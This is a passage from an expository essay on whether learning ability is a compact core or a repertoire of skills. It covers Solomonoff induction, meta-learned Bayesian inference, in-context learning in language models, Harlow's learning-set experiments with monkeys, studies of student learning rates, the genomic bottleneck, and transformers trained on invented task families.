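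In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff had turned the preference for short descriptions into a complete theory of prediction. In Solomonoff induction, the learner considers every program that could have produced the data, halves a program's prior for each extra bit of length, and applies Bayes' rule. By the formula above, the number of one-bit examples it needs to find a rule is roughly the length of the rule's description in bits. A rule that takes 50 bits to write down takes about 50 examples to learn, whether it concerns chess, grammar or the weather. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever finish. But the prior can be stated in one sentence and favours no particular subject, so a prior can be both compact and very broad.

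Goldblum and colleagues looked for a similar preference for simplicity in neural networks. They took a type of network designed for photographs and trained it on tables of data about things like advertisement clicks and airline delays, rearranged into images in which neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The networks still did well on new data, and a mathematical bound on their error, based on the simplicity of what they had learned, nearly matched their actual error. In another test, they measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to various sequences of numbers. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence got longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 assigned more probability to simple sequences than smaller versions did.

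They also had GPT-2 models generate ten-symbol binary strings. Models with random weights already produced simple strings far more often than complex ones, and trained models did so even more. This counts against a version of the collapse argument in which experience supplies the whole prior, because part of the prior came from the network's design. The evidence is modest, though, because "simple" here meant that the string repeated a short pattern, and a bias toward repetition is much narrower than a preference for short programs in general.

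A learner that prefers simple programs still needs learned priors. To recognise Jon, a Solomonoff learner first has to find a program that captures how faces vary, and because that program is long, finding it takes many examples. To recognise Mary, it can reuse most of that program and needs examples only for what is new. The learner thus develops specialised priors from its general one as tasks accumulate, and Baxter's b corresponds to the part it has to learn only once. When a task shares nothing with the earlier ones, the learner needs enough examples to find the whole program.

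### A prior is not an inference procedure

So far the learners have drawn the right conclusion from their examples without having to compute it, but real learners do have to. Suppose two people know that the code to a lock consists of two prime numbers, have no idea which, and then hear that the product of the numbers is 8,051. They had the same prior and now have the same evidence, which is enough to determine both numbers. If one of them can factor 8,051 into 83 and 97, that person opens the lock at once, while the other may spend all afternoon trying combinations. As in Sunehag's chess endgame, the difference lies in computation, which the Bayesian prior leaves out, just as Chollet's P and E do.

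Adding imperfect inference to the example with 1,024 rules gives an idea of how much this matters. Let r be the share of the available information that a learner actually extracts from each example, so that

$$\text{examples needed} \approx \frac{1}{r}\,\log_2 \frac{1}{\text{prior}(h)}$$

A learner with r = 0.5 needs twice as many examples as one with perfect inference and the same prior. With the learned prior, it needs about 6 examples for a favoured rule and about 27 for any other. A learner with perfect inference and an even prior needs 10 in both cases. A learned prior can therefore make up for poor inference on familiar tasks, but it slows the learner further on unfamiliar ones.

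Since r cannot exceed one, a learner whose inference has reached that limit can improve only by getting a better prior. Below the limit, raising r speeds up learning of all 1,024 rules, whereas a better prior speeds up some only by slowing down others. If general intelligence has a compact core, a good inference procedure is a natural candidate for it. In practice, though, r would vary from task to task, and a procedure that was excellent at arithmetic but poor at grammar would look more like one skill among many.

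A defender of the collapse argument could reply that the prior includes the inference procedure, since the learner has that procedure before the task begins. Step 5 then holds, but it means only that two learners who perform differently on the same evidence must differ internally. The stronger claim, that they differ only in which solutions they favour, is false for any learner whose inference is not ideal.

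### Learning to infer

The inference procedure can be learned too. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, explain how with an imaginary species of insect. A biologist has found three specimens, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose the mean lengths of species vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The three specimens average 14.3 cm, but Bayes' rule gives 13.8 cm as the best estimate, because species that large are uncommon.

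A network can learn to make this correction without anybody programming Bayes' rule into it. Engineers show it a few lengths from one species, have it predict the next, adjust its weights, and repeat this for many species. By a theorem from 1975, no other method of prediction scores better than the Bayesian one on average over the species, so training that rewards good predictions pushes the network towards Bayesian answers. In the insect example, Binz and colleagues found that the trained network's predictions closely resembled the exact Bayesian ones. They know of no theorem guaranteeing that training will find the best solution, but point out that it often comes close in practice.

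*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes such a network as an "amortized" Bayesian predictor. Training does the heavy computation once, and the frozen network then needs only one quick calculation per prediction. The same weights hold both the prior and the inference procedure, and as long as the tasks resemble the training tasks, we can't tell the two apart from the network's answers.

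Limiting a network's size can make it behave differently from an ideal learner. Binz and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dasgupta's team trained networks on probabilistic reasoning problems and varied the number of internal units. With a single unit, the network showed some well-known human biases, including base-rate neglect, in which people ignore how common something was to begin with. The training problems contained the base-rate information, but the network was too small to make full use of it.

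Binz and colleagues consider it a major advantage of meta-learning that nobody has to write down the prior. To show how arbitrary hand-written priors can be, they cite a model of how people learn relationships between quantities, whose designers assumed that 98.8% of the relationships people expect are linear, 1.1% are quadratic and 0.1% are something else. A network trained on real examples would learn the proportions from them. But this mostly shifts the problem to choosing the examples, because a network trained on the wrong ones learns the wrong proportions.

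The more serious criticism is about how well learned inference extends beyond its training. Ong, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Programming versus Meta-Learning as Models of Cognition*, reply that meta-learning works because the training and test data are sufficiently similar, whereas people also build, revise and reorganise whole theories of how the world works, and then reason from them. They suggest that learned inference is enough when a familiar model applies, but that the consequences of a new model have to be worked out afresh. They favour a rival approach that represents such theories as programs, and their short commentary doesn't measure how quickly learned inference gets worse on unfamiliar tasks. But they do point out that, to count as general, a learned inference procedure would need to work on hypotheses that its training never included.

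Human inference may not be a single general procedure either. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* points out that exact Bayesian calculation takes far too much computation for tasks such as learning words or working out causes, so the models that psychologists call Bayesian use other mechanisms to approximate it. The article quotes the psychologist Fei Xu, who regards Bayesian inference as a type of mechanism of which the brain may contain many instances. A mind could then follow Bayes' rule in every domain but use separate procedures to do so.

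### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Language models learn from examples in their context without being specifically trained to do so. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that they pick up this ability from ordinary documents. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. In a short biography, for instance, a nationality usually follows the name. Given the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". On this account, the model uses the examples to identify which of the patterns it already knows applies, as the learner with 1,024 rules did, rather than to learn a new task.

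Lists of examples are unusual text, since real biographies do not jump from one person to the next. Xie and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of language, that the predictions still become the best possible as examples accumulate, provided that each example reveals more about the pattern than the odd format obscures. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a later result of the same kind, an upper limit on the error of log(N)/τ, where N is the number of possible sources of the text and τ is the length of the context. With 1,024 sources, log(N) is the ten bits that a learner with an even prior needs to identify the right one.

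The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that the pattern behind the prompt is among those the model met in pretraining. It therefore assumes the limit on what a model can learn that the collapse argument would need to establish. The theory explains how a model can identify a task quickly when it already has the right hypothesis, but not whether a model can learn a task for which it has none.

Actual language models also depart from the ideal. The order of examples affects their answers, but it wouldn't affect a Bayesian learner that treated the examples as independent. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learners must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, this property means that a learner shouldn't be able to predict which way new evidence will move its beliefs, since it should already have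 moved them. So the prior that language models got from pretraining doesn't fully account for their learning efficiency, which also depends on how they process examples.

Xie and colleagues found a further sign of this in networks trained on a small artificial language. Larger networks learned better from examples in their context than smaller ones that were equally good at predicting the training text. The theory cannot explain the difference, because it assumes that every network models the training text perfectly. Perhaps the larger networks compute the consequences of the examples more accurately. But the difference could also lie in the networks' priors, because strings of examples are so unlike the training text that two networks can predict that text equally well and still assign different probabilities to such strings.

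## Monkeys and people who learned to learn

Psychologists studied how animals learn to learn long before anyone trained a neural network to do it. In 1942 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson wrote that laboratory subjects get better at learning the more experiments they go through, and drew two hypothetical graphs of the effect. Seven years later, as Thomas (2019) recounts in *Learning to learn*, the psychologist Harry Harlow published graphs of data from monkeys at the University of Wisconsin, and they looked much like Bateson's.

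In each problem of Harlow's *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949), a rhesus monkey faced a tray with two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a small well with food in it. The monkey moved one object aside and kept any food underneath. The experimenter then hid the tray, placed the objects on the left and right at random, and let the monkey choose again. Throughout each problem, the food stayed under the same object. After a set number of trials, a new problem began with two new objects.

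Eight monkeys worked through 344 problems. They had 50 trials on each of the first 32 and six on each of the next 200. On each of the last 112, they had about nine trials before Harlow moved the food to the other object without warning and continued the trials.

The monkey can only guess on the first trial of a problem, so the second trial is the first that can show whether it has learned. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first eight problems and on over 90% in the last 112. They needed many trials to settle on the right object at the start, but usually only one by the end.

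### A rule one line long

Harlow concluded that the monkeys had gained a "generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem" instead of 344 separate habits. His student Marvin Levine later named the behaviour "win-stay, lose-shift", in which the monkey keeps choosing a rewarded object and otherwise switches to the other one. The rule is simple and requires remembering only one object and one outcome. It works for any two objects the monkey can tell apart, including new ones.

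But the rule is narrow. It doesn't help a monkey find its way home or crack a nut, and it leads the monkey to the wrong object when the food alternates between the two. Six of Harlow's monkeys alternated between blocks of object problems and blocks in which only the side mattered, and the result suggested that each learning set works as a fairly isolated unit. So a learned ability to learn can be compact and apply to endlessly many new cases, yet cover only one kind of task.

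Training probably improved the monkeys' inference as well as their prior. An ideal Bayesian learner might start with four equally likely hypotheses: the food is always under one object, always under the other, always on the left or always on the right. The first trial eliminates two of them. The remaining two make the same prediction if the objects stay in place and opposite predictions if they swap sides. This learner gets 75% of second trials right, and learning that sides don't matter would take it to 100%. The monkeys started at 52%, so unless they were considering many stranger hypotheses, they were making very little use of what the first trial had shown them.

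Medin doubted that the monkeys had learned an abstract rule. In one experiment he describes, the experimenters replaced one of the two objects with a new one after the first trial. When they replaced the object the monkey had rejected, the monkey chose correctly 85% of the time. When they replaced the object it had chosen, its accuracy fell to chance, even though the first trial had settled whether the rejected object hid the food. A monkey following the rule should at least have switched to the rejected object after a failure.

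Reversal problems are another test, because win-stay, lose-shift solves them too. Chimpanzees trained on repeated reversals of a few pairs immediately solved new pairs efficiently, but in rhesus monkeys the transfer between the two kinds of problem was far from complete. Medin proposed that the monkeys had learned "what to expect". In his model, a monkey predicts the reward for each object and each side and follows the highest prediction. Over hundreds of problems, it comes to expect food from objects in general but not from sides, so it attends to the objects from the start of a new problem. A computer simulation of the model reproduced the improvement across problems and the typical errors.

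If Medin was right, Harlow's monkeys had mainly acquired a prior about where food tends to be, and otherwise learned by an ordinary process. They also hadn't lost their specific memories in gaining a general ability. Monkeys in a later experiment remembered 72 pairs of objects with about 90% accuracy after one to seven months, although Harlow had doubted that his monkeys could still solve old problems on the first trial.

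The choice of practice problems also mattered. After 2,000 trials on only six pairs of objects, monkeys were no better at new problems than untrained ones. Because the answers never changed, the monkeys seem to have learned those answers rather than how to solve new problems. But five monkeys that had practised on every combination of just four objects, with the winning object often changing, then solved problems with new objects almost immediately.

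Psychologists once hoped that Harlow's problems would rank species by learning ability. Thomas describes a graph from 1965 on which a rhesus monkey reached 85% on second trials after 400 problems, while a rat and a squirrel were at 60% after 1,800. J. M. Warren, who had published the graph, later gave up the comparison because the problems were visual and primates see far better than most mammals. When other researchers gave rats scented ping-pong balls and a slightly different task, three rats averaged 87% on second trials between their 16th and 30th problems. Much of the apparent difference in learning ability was probably a difference in what the animals brought to the task, as step 5 of the collapse argument predicts.

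### The same behaviour in a network with frozen weights

A monkey's brain changes all the time, so the monkey experiments can't separate the slow learning across problems from the fast learning within one. Engineers can easily separate the two in a network by freezing its weights. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) turned Harlow's problem into a task on a simulated screen. The network had to turn its view towards one of two photographs, winning a point for the right one and losing one for the wrong one. The same pair returned up to ten times in shuffled positions.

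The network was recurrent, so its internal activity fed back into itself and could carry information from one moment to the next. It also received its own last action and the resulting reward as inputs. The researchers trained it on 1,000 photographs by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Then they froze the weights and tested it on 1,000 photographs it had never seen. From the second trial of each problem onwards, it always chose the right photograph.

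Only 43% of training runs reached this level with the better of two network designs, and 26% did with the simpler one. These rates are for networks trained for 100,000 rounds, whereas Harlow's monkeys needed a few hundred problems. But the monkeys could already see and reach for things, and the network had to learn how to look at a screen.

The same researchers also trained networks to choose between two simulated slot machines. In some versions the machines' chances of paying out always added up to one, so a loss on one meant the other was more likely to pay out. Networks trained on these connected pairs learned to exploit the connection, but did worse on unconnected pairs than a network trained on those. Networks trained only on easy or medium pairs still did well on connected pairs of every difficulty, while those trained only on the hardest pairs generalised relatively poorly.

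Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) propose that animal brains work in a similar way. They suggest that the neurotransmitter dopamine drives slow changes in the connections of the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, and that these changes set up a second learning process that runs in the region's activity. In their simulations, training adjusted a network's weights with a step size of 0.00005. With its weights frozen, the network then revised its estimates of the payoffs in steps thousands of times larger, and did so faster when the payoffs kept changing, as people do. DeepMind (2018), where most of the team worked, presented a recreation of Harlow's experiment as part of this research.

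There is some direct evidence from animals. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment by Hattori and colleagues (2023) in which mice had to track which choice was currently rewarded. Improvement between sessions relied on changes in the connections within part of the prefrontal cortex, while adjustment within a session relied on ongoing activity there. This fits the division into an outer and an inner learner, but the experiment covers only one brain region and one kind of task.

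### Do people differ in how fast they learn?

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Ken Koedinger and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for fast learners in the records of teaching software. They analysed 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students, in 27 datasets covering mathematics, science and languages from elementary school to college. The software sets a series of questions on one skill, such as adding fractions, and gives further instruction after mistakes.

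The researchers fitted a straight line to each student's progress, using its starting height for initial knowledge and its slope for learning rate. They measured both in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%.

Students in the lower half began at about 55% correct and those in the upper half at about 75%, but nearly all improved at a similar pace of about 0.1 log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points, per question. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, express the same results as the number of questions a student needs to reach 80% correct. A student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needs about 13, and one at the 75th percentile needs about 4. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning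 rate need 8 and 7.

The student who needs 4 questions is about three times as efficient a learner as the one who needs 13. Koedinger's learning rate deliberately leaves out what students knew at the start, much as Chollet's formula tries to by counting priors separately. So if the finding holds, students differ in efficiency almost entirely because of what they already know, and step 5 would be roughly true of them.

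Justin Skycak, who has taught mathematics to accelerated classes, objects that the software starts measuring too late, because students have usually had a lecture or read a text on the topic before the first question. *Critique of Paper* compares a student who starts at 75% and needs three or four questions to reach 80% with one who starts at 55% and needs 13. Their learning rates are almost the same, at 0.08 and 0.09. But if both knew equally little before the lecture, the one who started at 75% learned much more from it, and the method counts that learning as prior knowledge.

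Skycak also reads the paper's figures as showing that students at the 75th percentile learn about twice as fast as those at the 25th. This criticism is weaker, because the medians that Lee and colleagues report imply a gap of only about 20%. Skycak's most striking example is a boy who got the top mark on a calculus exam after about 400 practice problems, while a class that had done about 4,000 averaged 3.6 out of 5. But the boy had also spent three years of weekends talking about mathematics with Skycak, which could have given him a better prior.

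Lee and colleagues found a statistical problem. Learning curves usually flatten out, so a line fitted to a student's first ten attempts is steeper than one fitted to 300. The records mix short and long sequences of attempts, and the long ones dominate. In one dataset, 16% of the sequences contain 80% of the answers. When the researchers kept only the first ten attempts on each skill, the estimated spread in learning rate rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in initial knowledge hardly changed.

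In sequences of ten or fewer attempts from a middle-school geometry tutor, a student one standard deviation above the average learned about twice as fast as a student one standard deviation below it. In longer sequences from the same tutor, the ratio was only about 1.2. Lee and colleagues conclude that the published estimate depends too much on which answers are included. They don't conclude that students learn at very different rates, because neither set of sequences gives the true figure.

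Other studies have found the same regularity. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, who work for Carnegie Learning, confirmed it in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* with over 15,000 students who used the company's software. They used the same statistical model, though, so the same problem probably applies. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analyzed more than 612,000 interactions in chemistry courses and found that students' preparation in mathematics affected where they started but hardly affected how fast they improved, even on topics that use a lot of mathematics.

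The software may also hide differences between learners. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* stresses that it creates favourable conditions, with active practice and immediate feedback. The software chooses the questions and points out mistakes, whereas a person facing an unfamiliar game has to do both alone. People who differ greatly in how well they explore could still make similar progress when the software does the exploring for them.

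### Can training make people better learners?

If learning ability is trainable, practice on the right tasks should make people quicker at learning unrelated things. Psychologists call benefits on tasks unlike the practised ones far transfer, and benefits on similar tasks near transfer. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed the evidence on chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training (exercises in holding and updating information in mind). Near transfer was common, but far transfer was small, and it was smaller in better-designed experiments, especially when the comparison group also did something engaging. In a larger analysis with colleagues in 2019, far transfer fell to about zero after corrections for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

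Schooling seems to do better. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. Brighter children tend to stay in school longer, so they used studies designed to separate that tendency from the effect of school. Some studies adjusted for an earlier intelligence test, some used laws that forced pupils to stay in school longer, and some compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. Each extra year of education raised IQ by between one and five points, depending on the method, and the gains persisted into old age.

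These findings are compatible, because brain training typically lasts a few dozen hours and repeats a handful of exercises, while school lasts for years and covers many subjects. The monkeys with six pairs of objects also gained nothing that carried over. But a higher IQ score doesn't prove that someone learns faster, since school could teach the particular skills that the tests contain. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined about 1,100 Scots who had taken a test at age 11 and others at about 70. The results best fitted a model in which education improved specific abilities directly, without raising a general ability behind them all. That favours the repertoire, although the evidence comes from one group, most of whom had left school in their teens.

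School may also teach people to manage their own thinking. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, argues that this ability, like typing, starts as a slow, deliberate strategy and becomes automatic with practice. An example would be noticing that one has misunderstood a paragraph and going back to it. Conway-Smith grades a skill by its success rate, the range of goals it can achieve and how well it adapts to new contexts. If a skill can be broad in this way, calling learning ability a skill doesn't imply that it is narrow. However, the dissertation offers a theory with computer models and doesn't show that people trained this way learn unrelated subjects faster.

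### Cognitive gadgets

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, goes further and argues that children acquire some of their basic learning mechanisms from other people. *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) distinguishes the mind's grist (what we know) from its mills (the processes that turn experience into knowledge). Everyone agrees that culture supplies much of the grist, but Heyes thinks it also builds several of the mills, including imitation, language and mindreading (the ability to work out what others think and want).

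Reading is the least controversial example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a reading faculty, yet literate adults have a patch of the visual cortex that responds specifically to written words. People can use reading to learn almost anything else, and every reader learned it from other people.

Imitation is more contested. Many psychologists have held that newborns copy facial gestures, which would require an inborn link between seeing a movement and making it. Heyes thinks babies learn this link from experience, for instance when adults copy them. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants four times in their first nine weeks and found them no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing a different one. Andrew Meltzoff, who had reported newborn imitation in the 1970s, replied with colleagues in 2018 that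 the same data show infants copying an adult who sticks out their tongue, and that flaws in the procedure hid their copying of other gestures.

For mindreading, Heyes points to a study of 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins, in which differences in upbringing explained most of the variation. This evidence is weaker than it looks because twin studies measure only the sources of differences between children. Children could all inherit the same mechanism and still differ in how much their families help them use it. Those who believe mindreading is inborn cite experiments in which 15-month-old infants looked longer when a person's actions did not fit that person's false belief. Later attempts to repeat such experiments have had mixed results.

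A more general objection is that people need some ability to learn before they can acquire the gadgets. Heyes accepts this, and thinks human babies inherit a friendlier temperament than other apes, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful versions of general abilities such as learning by association. Nativists, including defenders of Core Knowledge, think much more is inborn, so the dispute is about how many specialised mechanisms babies start with. If Heyes is right, an adult's learning ability consists of a general ability to learn plus the learning methods they have acquired.

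### What fits in a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated how much of this could be inborn in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). The human brain has about 100 billion neurons, and each connects to at least a thousand others. To specify one connection, a list would have to name its target among 100 billion candidates, which takes about 37 bits. The whole wiring diagram would take

$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits.}$$

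The genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds two bits, which makes six billion bits in total, or about 750 megabytes. The figure of three gigabytes in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay is based on a whole byte per letter. The diagram is about 600,000 times too big to fit in the genome, so the genome can only contain rules for growing a brain. Zador named this limit the "genomic bottleneck".

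The genome's size alone doesn't establish that whatever lets a newborn learn is a compact core. Zador himself argues that animals depend heavily on inborn behaviour. For example, spiders hunt without being taught, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. The genome can therefore encode quite specific abilities. Its 750 megabytes, equivalent to the text of several hundred long novels, could not hold an adult's knowledge, but they could hold instructions for hundreds of specialised learning mechanisms. Such a collection would look more like a repertoire than a compact core.

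The argument also concerns newborns, who can't learn chess in an afternoon. An adult who can do so has had decades of experience, and the adult brain has room for far more information than the genome could have supplied. Some of that information is random variation, but some is knowledge and habits of learning. The genome therefore limits the size of the outer learner's starting point but leaves open the size of the finished inner learner.

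Language models have an even tighter bottleneck, because the code that defines a network and trains it from random weights is tiny compared with a genome. Yet the weights it produces can fill terabytes. If a compact starting point proved that the finished mind has a compact core, language models would have one too, and so would Chollet's lookup table, whose program is shorter still.

### Is pretraining a kind of evolution?

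In the autumn of 2025, three AI researchers discussed with Patel whether pretraining does for language models what evolution did for people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way to get a starting point for further learning. He said the comparison fails because the two produce different things. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution encoded much of the machinery in its genes. Pretraining copies a vast amount of knowledge from the internet, and in the process develops the circuits that let a model learn in context. Karpathy suspected that the knowledge gets in the way, and wanted to strip out most of it and keep the circuits, leaving what he called a "cognitive core".

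Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejected the comparison. In his view, animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, while a model that predicts what people would write has no goal in the world and no way to find out that it was wrong. Patel replied that people learn a great deal by imitating others, and that imitation can supply a useful prior for later trial-and-error learning. Harlow's problems and their network version fit Sutton's description well, because the learner acts and receives food or points. But in-context learning in language models arose from text prediction alone, so trial and error isn't the only process that can produce an inner learner.

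Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepted that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move from little data. He doubted that it explains language, mathematics or programming, because they are too recent. Since people also learn these quickly and robustly, he inferred that humans have a better learning algorithm than models do. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He compared a person to a student who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has a better career.

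Sutskever's inference has a gap, because people invented mathematics and language and shaped them to suit human learners. A notation or a grammar that children could not pick up would not have survived. Human priors may therefore fit both subjects well even though evolution never prepared us for them. But the small size of the genome supports his view. Evolution can't have passed on anything like what a model takes from its training text, yet people learn from far less language.

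Whether people still generalise from less data depends on which data we count. If we count only the data from within a new task, GPT-6 Astra has already erased the human advantage on most ARC-AGI-3 levels. If we count everything since birth for people and since random weights for models, people are still far ahead in language. The BabyLM competition has tested this since 2023 by limiting language models to 100 million words or fewer, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence. In its first year, the best entries did better on some grammar tests than models trained on trillions of words. Grammar is a small part of what a teenager can do with that much experience, and these results are little evidence of whether such a model could learn an unfamiliar game.

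## Small transformers trained on invented families of tasks

To measure how widely a learning ability applies, researchers invent families of tasks and train small networks on them. They know every task the network was trained on, and in simple families they can calculate exactly how an ideal learner would answer. Recalling stored tasks and applying a general method then lead to different answers, so the network's answers show which it is using.

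Most of these networks are transformers, the design used in GPT-3 and its successors. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the sequence use information from the positions before it.

### Working out prices from receipts

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to learn linear functions, which multiply each input number by a fixed amount and add up the results. Learning such a function from examples is like working out the prices of 20 goods from receipts that show only quantities and totals. The quantities are the inputs, the prices are the fixed amounts and the totals are the outputs.

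For each training sequence, the researchers drew random prices for 20 items and made a series of receipts with random quantities of each. The transformer received the quantities on each receipt in turn and had to predict the total before seeing it. Every sequence used new prices, so the transformer trained on 32 million different price lists. The researchers then froze its weights and tested it on new lists.

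No method can do better on this problem than least squares, which finds the prices with the smallest total squared error on the receipts so far. Twenty receipts are enough to determine 20 prices, so least squares then makes no error. On a scale where always guessing zero scores 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 receipts and 0.0006 after 40.

Remembering similar lists from training can't explain the transformer's low error. Garg and colleagues estimated that a learner using the best match among all 32 million training lists would have an error of about 0.2, over 300 times the transformer's. Another transformer, trained on only 10,000 lists, did nearly as well, although the best match among those would give an error of about 0.5.

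The same method worked for other families of functions, with a separate network for each. One family was small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes/no questions about the inputs. After 100 examples, the transformer's error on new trees was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a popular algorithm for learning trees. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when the researchers gave it only the sign of each input (positive or negative), which was all the trees depended on. The transformer had probably gained a better prior, since it had been trained on huge numbers of trees of exactly this kind.

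### When only the training tasks seem to exist

Storing price lists is pointless when the supply of new ones is endless. For *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead drew a fixed set of price lists for eight goods and used only those in training. The receipts were always new, and their totals contained small random errors.

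Two ideal methods exist for this problem. The stored-task method assumes that the receipts come from one of the training lists. It estimates the prices as a weighted average of those lists:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here w_i is the i-th training list, S_i is the sum of its squared errors on the receipts so far, and σ² = 0.25 is the variance of the random errors. A list with S = 1 gets about 55 times the weight of one with S = 3, so a few receipts usually single out one list.

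The general method, ridge regression, assumes that the prices could be anything, though values near zero are more likely:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

X contains the quantities, y contains the totals, and I is the identity matrix. Without the term σ²I, this is ordinary least squares. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero, and its effect shrinks as the number of receipts grows.

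Both methods follow Bayes' rule and differ only in their priors. The stored-task method assigns zero probability to every list outside the training set, so it can never learn one. Yet training rewards this method, because every training receipt comes from a stored list. A network that learned its training task perfectly would never handle a new list well.

With up to about 64 training lists, the transformer behaved like the stored-task method and did badly on new lists. With more, it started to beat that method on new lists but lost some accuracy on the old ones. To find where the change happens, Raventós and colleagues trained networks on two and four times as many receipts per list and measured how far their predictions were from those of ridge regression. The extra receipts moved the network away from ridge regression when there were 1,024 to 16,384 lists and closer to it when there were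 32,768 or more, so the threshold lies between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same result. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 lists.

The researchers also tested price lists halfway between two training lists. A network trained on 32 lists did as badly on these as the stored-task method, while one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression. The threshold rose only from roughly 16,000 lists for eight goods to roughly 65,000 for 32 goods. The number of lists needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of goods, so the network can't have succeeded by storing a list close to every new one.

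### Scrambled digits

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with images in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixels of every image in the same random way and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might be labeled 8. The transformer saw a series of mixed images with their labels and had to label the next one.

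The transformer's behaviour changed twice as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, it labelled images correctly from the start of a sequence and didn't improve with further examples, so it had memorised the tasks. With more tasks, it improved as it saw more examples in the sequence, but only on tasks from its training, presumably because it used the examples to work out which of those tasks it had been given. Once it had trained on at least 8,192 tasks, it also improved on new ones.

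The network's size also mattered. The researchers trained ordinary classifiers that saw a single image without any examples, and the number of tasks these could fit grew in proportion to their size. Transformers above a certain size could handle a seemingly unlimited number. But Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their small transformer raised the number of tasks it needed before it generalised. A network probably needs a certain capacity to carry out a general method, and any extra capacity makes it easier to store tasks.

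Kirsch and colleagues then tested whether a transformer trained only on scrambled digits could learn other kinds of images. The table compares its accuracy after 99 examples with that of ordinary training, which adjusts a network's weights after every example. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Test images | Transformer with frozen weights | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74% | 70% |
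| Clothing | 62% | 51% |
| Japanese characters | 53% | 38% |
| House numbers in photographs | 15% | 10% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 19% | 15% |

The transformer did as well on images of clothing as one trained on scrambled clothing images, so its learning ability extended well beyond digits. Within these limits, it learned faster than a standard hand-designed algorithm. It did poorly on photographs, but so did ordinary training with so few examples.

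The networks often learned the general method suddenly. In one run, the training error barely changed for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. But the plateau disappeared when the researchers used the same shuffle of the labels for part of every training batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first. Suddenness can therefore depend on how training is arranged, which is another reason not to take it as a sign of a compact core.

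### Abilities that fade with more training

A transformer can also lose a general method it has learned. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on data where they could get the right answer either from the context or from memory of earlier training. In-context learning appeared first and then gave way to memory. The training error kept falling throughout, so it would not have revealed the change.

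In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens inside a two-layer transformer. They showed it two labeled handwritten characters, then another drawing of one of them. Each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the matching character's label from the context or recall it from training. To tell which it did, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. Early in training the network gave the swapped label, and much later it gave the one it had learned.

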